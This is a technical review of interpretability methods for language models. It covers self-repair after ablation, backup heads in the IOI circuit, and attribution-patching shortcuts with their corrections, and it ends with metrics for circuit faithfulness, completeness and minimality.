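After the IOI study, researchers investigated whether compensation happens in other models and what produces it. McGrath and colleagues studied a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model as it completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the top prediction and by how much that prediction's logit dropped after resample ablation with 15 other prompts.

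McGrath et al. (2023) expected ablating a layer to lower the top prediction's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer increased the contribution of attention layer 20 and left the other attention layers almost unchanged. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top prediction's logit, did so less after the ablation.

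This model was trained without dropout, so compensation can occur without it. The compensation was incomplete, since ablation still lowered the prediction on average.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained part of the compensation in the IOI circuit by showing that head 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is predicting at that point. When the name movers are removed, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker at head 10.7, so the head suppresses it less. This reduced suppression makes up for some of the loss, even though the head's mechanism is unchanged.

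#### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn over one million tokens and repeated the test in other model families. With DE for the ablated head's direct effect on the correct token, they define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

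If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the model did better without the head.

Some of the self-repair needs no other head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream. The new divisor $S'$ is then smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head with only this normalisation after it,

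$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution.

On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, resample ablation increased the scale in this way 91% of the time, mean ablation 99% and zero ablation 100%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they treat this as a rough guide. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation during the test.

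They also traced the late MLP response to small groups of neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's reaction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the single most important neuron repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved vary with the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

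Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text even when the name movers are intact. The backups also begin to do so in the intact model if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the first to act removes the signal. They also note, again from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired.

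They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. They were fairly optimistic about circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter much more than the rest and can still be detected when other components partly compensate for their removal. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned the search that found the backups into a general method. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of components already known to matter, such as the name movers, and the method measures how much the effect of each remaining component grows when $S$ is removed.

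Write $z_M$ for the model's logits after ablating a set $M$, and $z_\varnothing$ for its normal logits. The score of a candidate $u$ is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

The first term is the size of $u$'s effect without $S$, and the second is the size of its effect in the intact model. To measure the size of a logit change $v$, the method uses

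$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p_0(t)\,(v_t - \bar v)^2\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_0(t)\,v_t$$

where $p_0(t)$ is the intact model's probability for token $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and positions. This is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, so a shift that raises every logit equally counts as zero. The method does not need to know which answer is correct.

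A head scores zero if it is equally important with and without $S$, above zero if it becomes more important, and below zero if it becomes less important. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, the method needs 284 evaluations, two for the reference states and two for each head.

#### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A small example shows why. Let a model's output be

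$$y = s + (1 - s)\,b + 0 \cdot n$$

where $s$ is the primary component, $b$ is its backup and $n$ is irrelevant. All three equal 1 in the intact model, so $y = 1$. Setting $b$ to zero changes nothing, and neither does setting $n$ to zero. Small changes to either also have no effect, so their gradients are both zero. Any score based on these activations, gradients and single ablations has to treat $b$ and $n$ alike.

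Setting $s$ to zero makes the output $y = b$. Removing the backup now lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

Gong and colleagues also show that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with $S$. If $S$ contains three name movers, a backup may have seven interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair, and one with all three together. The method measures their sum without measuring each one. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a component with a low score may still interact with $S$.

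#### Results on the IOI circuit

The researchers tested whether the score ranks the eight published backups above the other heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Measurement | AUC |
|---|---|
| Intact model only, best method tested | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
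| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing matched wrong sets | 0.40 |

Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads as a control, because any large disruption might change how much the remaining heads matter. They searched 5,000 random sets and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is disrupted.

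Freezing the normalisation raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result. The average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model method. This is a large improvement, but some of the top-ranked heads are still outside the published group.

The published labels are also an imperfect standard because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their effect after the same removal. A measure closer to the original selection method reached 0.971, but it requires knowing the two names in advance.

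To test whether other heads compensate for the name movers, the researchers removed the name movers and held other heads at their normal outputs. On their prompts, removing the name movers alone lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight published backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The drop was 0.90 when they held the eight heads with the highest scores and 0.27 when they held eight random heads, although the random result varied widely.

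Incompleteness here means the difference between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The researchers also removed each group of eight along with the name movers and compared the result with that of removing the published backups.

| Eight heads | Incompleteness after adding them | Gap in logit difference from removing the published backups |
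|---|---|---|
| Largest growth in effect | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Largest effect after removal | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The simpler ranking in the second row gives lower incompleteness, so incompleteness alone is not evidence for the new score. Gong and colleagues argue that the simpler ranking selects generally influential heads instead of the backups, and the larger gap supports this argument. But the gap for their own method is not much smaller than the gap for random heads. The strongest evidence for the method is therefore the comparison with wrong sets and the test that holds heads at their normal outputs.

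Outside the IOI backups, the evidence is positive but weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected induction heads to a circuit always worked better than adding random ones. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads.

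The method must start from a known set of important components. It can find what replaces the name movers, but it cannot find the first member of a redundant group when removing any single member has little apparent effect.

### Compensation as a fixed opposition

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the primary heads are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the primary signal. In their account, when an ablation weakens that signal, these components oppose it less, and the change looks like repair.

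They tested this on four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model judged whether a factual statement was true or false. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the fact that made the statement true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

#### The dose and the affine law

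They then varied the core's signal gradually instead of deleting it. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one prompt and $a'$ its activation on the paired prompt. With $m$ for the midpoint between them, the neuron is set to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a)$$

The dose is $\lambda$. At 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at 0 its activation is the same for both prompts, and at −1 it has the activation from the opposite prompt.

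At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later neuron or other direction $r$ contributes to the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with its value on the paired prompt, where they had shifted the core by the same amount in the opposite direction, and recorded how much the verdict's lead shrank. Their affine law states that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

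Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the contribution changes with the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight.

On true statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an effect on the correct verdict's lead that varies linearly with dose, with a slope of −0.73 and an intercept of −0.33. It lowers the lead by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 at dose 0. At dose −1, where the core signals the wrong verdict, it raises the lead by 0.40. A researcher who compared only the intact model with dose 0 would record 0.73 of compensation, even though the neuron follows the same line throughout.

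This account also suggests why ablation results are noisy. If a core neuron has activations 4 and 2 on a pair of prompts, setting it to zero corresponds to a dose of −3. If the activations are 4 and −4, setting it to zero corresponds to a dose of 0. The same ablation can therefore strongly reverse the signal on one pair and erase it on another.

#### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights. They fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

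These results show a smooth, nearly linear response, but they do not establish that it is exactly linear. Joining the measurements at neighbouring doses gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points gave about a sixth. The response also levels off below dose −1, so the linear law does not cover the stronger disturbances that an ablation can cause.

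They repeated the test on the IOI circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapping the two names within each prompt pair. The third name mover, 10.0, was among the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that the intervention could reach. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They classify one of the seven, 11.6, as a backup name mover, although it is not among the eight that Wang and colleagues published.

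Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. This agrees with the earlier finding that the head suppresses the current prediction. The other negative name mover, 11.10, did not follow the law at first because it responded mostly through 10.7. When the researchers included 10.7 in the core, 11.10's response became nearly linear. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded.

The slopes were larger for heads whose query weights aligned more closely with what the core writes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Key and value weights showed no such relation. This fits the idea that later heads adjust where they attend according to what the name movers have already written, but with only ten heads the evidence is no more than suggestive.

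### Harmless ablations without repair

An ablation can also look harmless when no component compensates for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows this in a model whose components add up to a total, the sign of which determines the decision.

Suppose two components each contribute 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B. The totals are 2 and −1, so the model makes opposite decisions. Patching either component from A into B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which reverses the decision on B. Removing either component leaves −0.5, so the decision on B stays the same. Each component therefore looks decisive when patched alone but dispensable when ablated alone, even though neither changes its output in response to the other.

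Patching and ablation give different results because they change component $i$'s contribution by different amounts. If the component contributes $c_i(A)$ on A and $c_i(B)$ on B, patching its value from A into B changes the total by $c_i(A) - c_i(B)$, while ablating it in B changes the total by $-c_i(B)$, so the size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other.

The theory is named for what happens when an ablation removes the whole difference between two prompts. Suppose the totals are again 2 and −1, and the removed components contribute 1.5 to the first and −1.5 to the second. Both totals become 0.5, so the model makes the first prompt's decision on both and is always right on the first and always wrong on the second. A researcher who tested only prompts of the first kind would see no change in the decision, even though the ablation had removed all the information that separated the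 two cases.

Khemais calls this conditional collapse. It happens exactly when the removed contributions average to zero over the pair and the remaining components treat both prompts alike. When these conditions hold only approximately, the theory gives the size of the deviation. In small trained transformers, only about one pair in ten met a version of the conditions strict enough to guarantee collapse, but about four times as many pairs collapsed.

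Real transformers are not fully additive. Removing a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so the MLP's output usually changes too. In 39 tests on the small transformers, the additive model's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

### Telling the accounts apart

Khemais's example shows that a harmless ablation alone does not establish self-repair, but it cannot explain the compensation in the IOI circuit. In a purely additive model, removing a head lowers the logit by exactly that head's direct effect, so self-repair under Rushing and Nanda's definition is zero. Holding other heads at their normal outputs would make no difference. In the IOI circuit, holding the published backup heads at their normal outputs made the damage worse, so those heads do respond to the removal.

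Weakening the name movers' signal slightly would help to distinguish dormant backups from counterweights. If the signal fell by 10%, a counterweight should show about a tenth of the response it shows when the signal is gone, while a backup that switches on only after a large loss should show almost none. The results from halving the signal favour the counterweight pattern for the seven IOI heads that follow the law. Gong and colleagues found that removing one, two and then three name movers increases the backups' response, but either kind of component could produce that result.

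The IOI slopes also seem too small to explain all the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues tested six of the eight published backups, and the slopes of those six add up to −0.26. If their effects add, erasing the core's signal would raise their joint contribution by about 0.26. Gong and colleagues saw the direct contribution of all eight rise by 1.11. However, the two figures come from different measures, and the second was taken after all three name movers were removed, so the gap only weakly suggests that the dose experiment missed something.

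In the dose experiment, changing the dose changes only what distinguishes the two prompts, so whatever the name movers write on both prompts stays in place at every dose. If this shared output includes a signal such as "a name has already been copied", an ablation can remove it but the dose experiment never does. A backup head that activates when this signal disappears would have a slope near zero and still take over after an ablation. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 fit this description, since they copy names much as the name movers do but barely responded to the dose.

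An experiment could separate the two parts of the name movers' output. The researcher would first remove only what the paired prompts share, then only what distinguishes them, and record how heads 10.1 and 10.6 respond each time. If a head responded only to the first removal, that would be evidence that it is a dormant backup. A circuit for the intact model could reasonably omit a dormant backup, although the circuit would then fail to predict what happens after damage. A counterweight already affects the intact model's answer, so omitting it would be a false negative.

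## Gradient shortcuts and the components they miss

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component it tests. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for the neurons of a large model. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a component, which gives 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. At a thousand runs per second, testing them all on one pair of prompts would take about a month.

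Large searches therefore estimate the effects first and run exact tests only on the components with the highest estimates. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) timed one such shortcut in Llama-3.1-8B. On long passages it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching. On IOI, however, its top 20 heads included only 14 of the 20 that exact patching ranked highest.

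### Attribution patching

The most common shortcut is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed. It assumes that the score responds to a change in a component along a straight line. The gradient gives the slope of that line, and multiplying it by the change in activation gives the estimated effect:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{noise}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x_{\text{clean}})}$$

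Here $n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$, and $L$ is the score. If an activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is −0.4. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the amount of computation barely depends on the number of components.

The estimates can be too high or too low, but overestimates are easier to catch. Suppose a researcher ranks a million components by estimated effect and patches the top thousand exactly. If the estimate for one of them was too high, the exact test reveals this with one run. If a component with a large effect ranks 500,000th, the researcher never tests it, and finding it would require the exhaustive search that the shortcut was meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on false negatives and identified two common causes, saturated attention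 and cancellation.

### Saturated attention

A head's queries and keys affect the output only through the attention softmax. When one token has nearly all the attention, the softmax is saturated, so a small change in the query or key barely affects the output. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even if a large change would shift the head's attention to a different token.

With two competing tokens, the attention to the first depends only on the gap $g$ between their scores:

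$$A(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad A'(g) = A(g)\,\big(1 - A(g)\big)$$

Suppose the gap is 8 on the clean prompt, so the first token gets 0.9997 of the attention. Patching in the query from the other prompt moves the gap to −1, and the attention falls to 0.269, a true change of −0.73. The gradient at the clean prompt is 0.000335, and multiplying it by the change of −9 in the gap gives a predicted change of −0.003. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 240.

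Starting from the other prompt produces the opposite error. The gradient at a gap of −1 is 0.197, so the predicted rise in attention is 1.77, even though attention cannot exceed 1. The direction of the patch can therefore determine whether saturation produces a false negative or a false positive.

AtP*, the corrected method from Kramár and colleagues, computes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for what comes after it. To estimate a query's effect, it combines the query from the noise prompt with the clean keys, recomputes the attention weights, and multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. In the example, it would use the true change of −0.73. If moving all the attention to the second token would lower the logit difference by 2, the estimated effect becomes −1.46 instead of −0.006.

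Correcting keys takes more computation than correcting queries, because changing one key affects the attention from every later position. But the other tokens keep the same weights relative to each other, so the method can compute the new weights without repeating the whole softmax for each key. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

### Cancelling effects

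A component can also affect the output through several routes whose effects nearly cancel. A small error in the estimate for one route can then remove most of the estimated total effect.

Suppose a head raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the head look a tenth as important as it is.

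AtP* addresses this with a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. With $L$ layers and $\hat I_\ell(n)$ for the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the score is

$$\hat c(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|\right]$$

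In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00 for the head in the example. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The twelve estimates sum to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the head moves well up the ranking.

To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for three neurons that GradDrop had recovered in Pythia-12B. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation, but the third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect routes.

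### Results on the Pythia models

The researchers tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They checked components in order of estimated effect and counted how many runs it took to confirm those with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching already needed fewer runs than the alternatives, which included patching random groups of components together.

Most of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys. On a pair of prompts asking for the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, many queries and keys in Pythia-12B had large true effects but low estimated ranks. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these errors, and GradDrop helped with some of the rest. The remaining false negatives were a small minority, since finding 90% of the important components took far less work than finding all of them.

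GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often depends on the particular pair of prompts. They recommend the full method for a single pair, the softmax correction alone for attention components over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts. They give a statistical bound on the effects that AtP* may still miss.

These tests compare the estimates with exact patching rather than with circuits found by hand. AtP* therefore also misses the components that exact patching misses.

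### Edge attribution patching

Circuit searches often need scores for connections as well as components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. EAP scores every edge in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced EAP for circuit discovery, but found only a weak match between its scores and those from exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, EAP's estimates were about twice the true effects. A search can still recover a good circuit from inaccurate scores if the most important edges rank near the top.

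In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so they were pruned as disconnected. This pruning left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges, and larger circuits failed completely until they reached 1,000 edges.

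#### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the influence of inputs. Instead of using the gradient only at the clean prompt, it blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings in several proportions and averages the gradients from those runs:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = (z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

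Here $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. The researchers used $m = 5$.

This largely fixes the problem of flat gradients. If the gap in the attention example moves evenly from −1 to 8 along the path, the average of five gradients predicts a change of −0.53, which is much closer to the actual −0.73 than the single gradient's −0.003. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find circuits for editing a model's factual knowledge, because saturation can make plain EAP miss key intermediate nodes.

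EAP-IG also lets researchers use the KL divergence as the score. At the clean prompt, the divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because it also computes gradients on blended inputs, where they are no longer zero.

Even with averaging, the scores differ from the effects of exact patching because every component changes at once along the path. An edge's score therefore mixes its own effect with its interactions with other components. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG did not consistently have lower estimation error than EAP. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching than EAP's did, but its ranking of edges agreed more closely with exact patching only for about the first 50 edges.

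On IOI, with the logit difference as the score, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. On a task that involves naming categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", EAP-IG with the KL divergence outperformed exact patching. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have done better by leaving out heads that work against the answer. They selected edges by absolute score to keep such heads and so find complete circuits, but they did not test completeness.

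### A second-order correction

In the most detailed recent study of these errors, *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that the errors come mainly from how the network downstream of the patched component responds, not from the nonlinearity at the component itself. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

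Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the attribution patching estimate and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Computing all of $H$ would be too expensive, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass. The total time is about three times that of attribution patching.

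The same term shows which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, so a higher score means a less reliable estimate. They suggest screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those that exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the results were:

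| Model | Components flagged | Fall in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

Correcting every attention head in these models lowered the error by 72%, 90% and 90%, so the selective version misses much of the possible improvement. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the flag caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

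#### The missing head in the IOI circuit

In GPT-2 small, the correction recovers head 4.11, which is part of the IOI circuit. The head has the seventh-largest effect under exact patching, but attribution patching estimates its effect as 0.174 instead of 0.765 and ranks it 27th. The published circuit has 26 heads, so a list of the top 26 would leave it out. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction raises its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but in the original study it is a previous-token head.

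#### When one step is not enough

The correction assumes that the curvature at the starting point describes the whole patch. In the saturated attention example, the curve is nearly flat at a gap of 8, so its curvature there is tiny too. The reliability score is 4.5, which correctly flags the estimate, but the correction barely improves it. Dividing the patch into five steps and applying the correction at each one works much better:

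| Method | Predicted change in attention |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean prompt | −0.003 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.017 |
| Average of five gradients | −0.53 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.77 |
| True change | −0.73 |

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, relative to the range of true effects. On IOI in Pythia-410M, one step raised this error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. In GPT-2 small, five steps lowered it from 18% to 3%. Factual prompts were harder, and in Llama-3.1-8B the error fell only from 53% to 49%.

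Zhang and Wang also report a lower error on attention heads in Pythia-410M, 1.0% compared with 2.9% for AtP*. This comparison is not a fair test of AtP* because they scored the outputs of whole heads, while the softmax correction in AtP* applies to queries and keys. They also wrote their own version of AtP*, and their description of GradDrop does not match the procedure Kramár and colleagues published.

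Even a perfect correction would only reproduce exact patching, so it would not find a backup head that has no effect in the intact model.

### Learning from a few exact tests

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for untested components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components, take the median error of the estimates for that sample, and add it to the estimate for every untested component. They use the remaining computing time for exact tests of the components with the largest estimates. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to test the components with the largest estimates.

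However, every untested neuron gets the same adjustment, so the method cannot identify a neuron whose effect the gradient has badly underestimated. With many prompts, Zhang and colleagues can instead learn a separate correction for each attention head. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect that selection bias caused the increase. They choose which heads to measure by the size of the original estimates, and on factual prompts they measured only 13% to 18% of the heads. A head whose estimate is too small on every prompt may never be measured, which would leave its estimate uncorrected.

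## Measuring what a circuit leaves out

Every search method can miss components, so researchers also test the finished circuit. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit matched the model (faithfulness), left nothing out (completeness) and contained nothing unnecessary (minimality).

### The three criteria

Write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when researchers mean-ablate every head outside a circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ for the average in the full model. The faithfulness criterion is that the gap

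$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

should be small. For the IOI circuit, the gap is 0.46. The circuit therefore reaches 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues use an example to show why a high faithfulness score is not enough. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, in parallel, and either one alone can produce the answer. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ gets a perfect faithfulness score, even though $C_1$ is only half of what the model uses.

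To detect the missing half, the researcher removes the same set of components $K$ from the circuit and from the model, then compares what remains. The result is the incompleteness score:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A complete circuit has a low score for every subset $K$ of its components. In the example, removing all of $C_1$ leaves the circuit empty, but the model still answers correctly using $C_2$. The score is therefore high, so $C_1$ is incomplete.

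Minimality also depends on removing sets. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The combined circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$ passes, because each part of $C_1$ matters once $C_2$ is gone. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found a set for every head that gave a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The change can go in either direction. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, also removing 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

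### Choosing which heads to remove

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues chose $K$ in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers.
- They built sets with a greedy search. At each step they drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added the one that seemed to increase the incompleteness score most.

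The first two methods gave low scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) One of the sets it found contained name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous-token head 2.2. Most of the sets mixed classes like this, so they show that the circuit and the model respond differently to damage, but not which component is missing. The greedy search tried only a tiny fraction of the subsets, so there may be larger gaps that it didn't find.

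Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on a naive circuit, which has 13 heads and leaves out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and the heads with more diffuse attention.

| Circuit | Gap from the full model | Random sets and whole classes | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 26 heads | 0.46 | Small gaps | Gaps up to 3.09 |
| Naive, 13 heads | 0.1 | Large gaps | Similarly large gaps |

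The naive circuit matches the model's normal performance more closely than the larger circuit does, but it is easier to show that it is incomplete. When the same heads were removed from the model and the naive circuit, the model often performed much better. Adding the other 13 heads worsened the circuit's faithfulness score but made it behave more like the model when heads were removed, except when the greedy search had chosen which heads to remove.

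Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, note that the incompleteness score does not always match the everyday meaning of "incomplete". If $K$ is empty, the score equals the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit always counts as incomplete. In their example, component A does the whole task, while two other components always output −1 and +1, which cancel. A circuit containing A and the −1 component fails the task, so it is incomplete by this definition. Removing the −1 component makes the circuit complete, because A alone passes.

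The same example exposes a weakness in the minimality test. The circuit with all three components counts as minimal because removing either constant alone ruins the output, even though removing both together does no harm. The paper also notes that a complete circuit must include every backup head, a choice it calls debatable.

### When leaving out harmful heads improves the score

Some components lower the score, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. In the IOI minimality tests, removing both negative name movers raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the model's 3.56. The size of the increase is uncertain because the table that reports 4.07 gives the circuit a starting value of 2.62, while the main text implies 3.10.

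The circuit scores 0.51 above the model without the negative name movers, and the published circuit scores 0.46 below it, so the two are about equally faithful if only the size of the gap counts. The naive circuit may have done so well because it leaves out both the negative name movers, which raises its score, and helpful heads, which lowers it, and these effects can largely cancel.

The effect can be much larger, as in Gao and Gao's circuit for in-context learning. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examines garden-path sentences, whose openings lead readers to a wrong interpretation. For one type of sentence, the circuit had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was about three and a half times the model's.

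Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR, which rewards high performance, to find components that help with the task. To explain the whole algorithm, they suggest CMD, which measures distance from the model's own performance. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can also favour a ranking that puts harmful components last.

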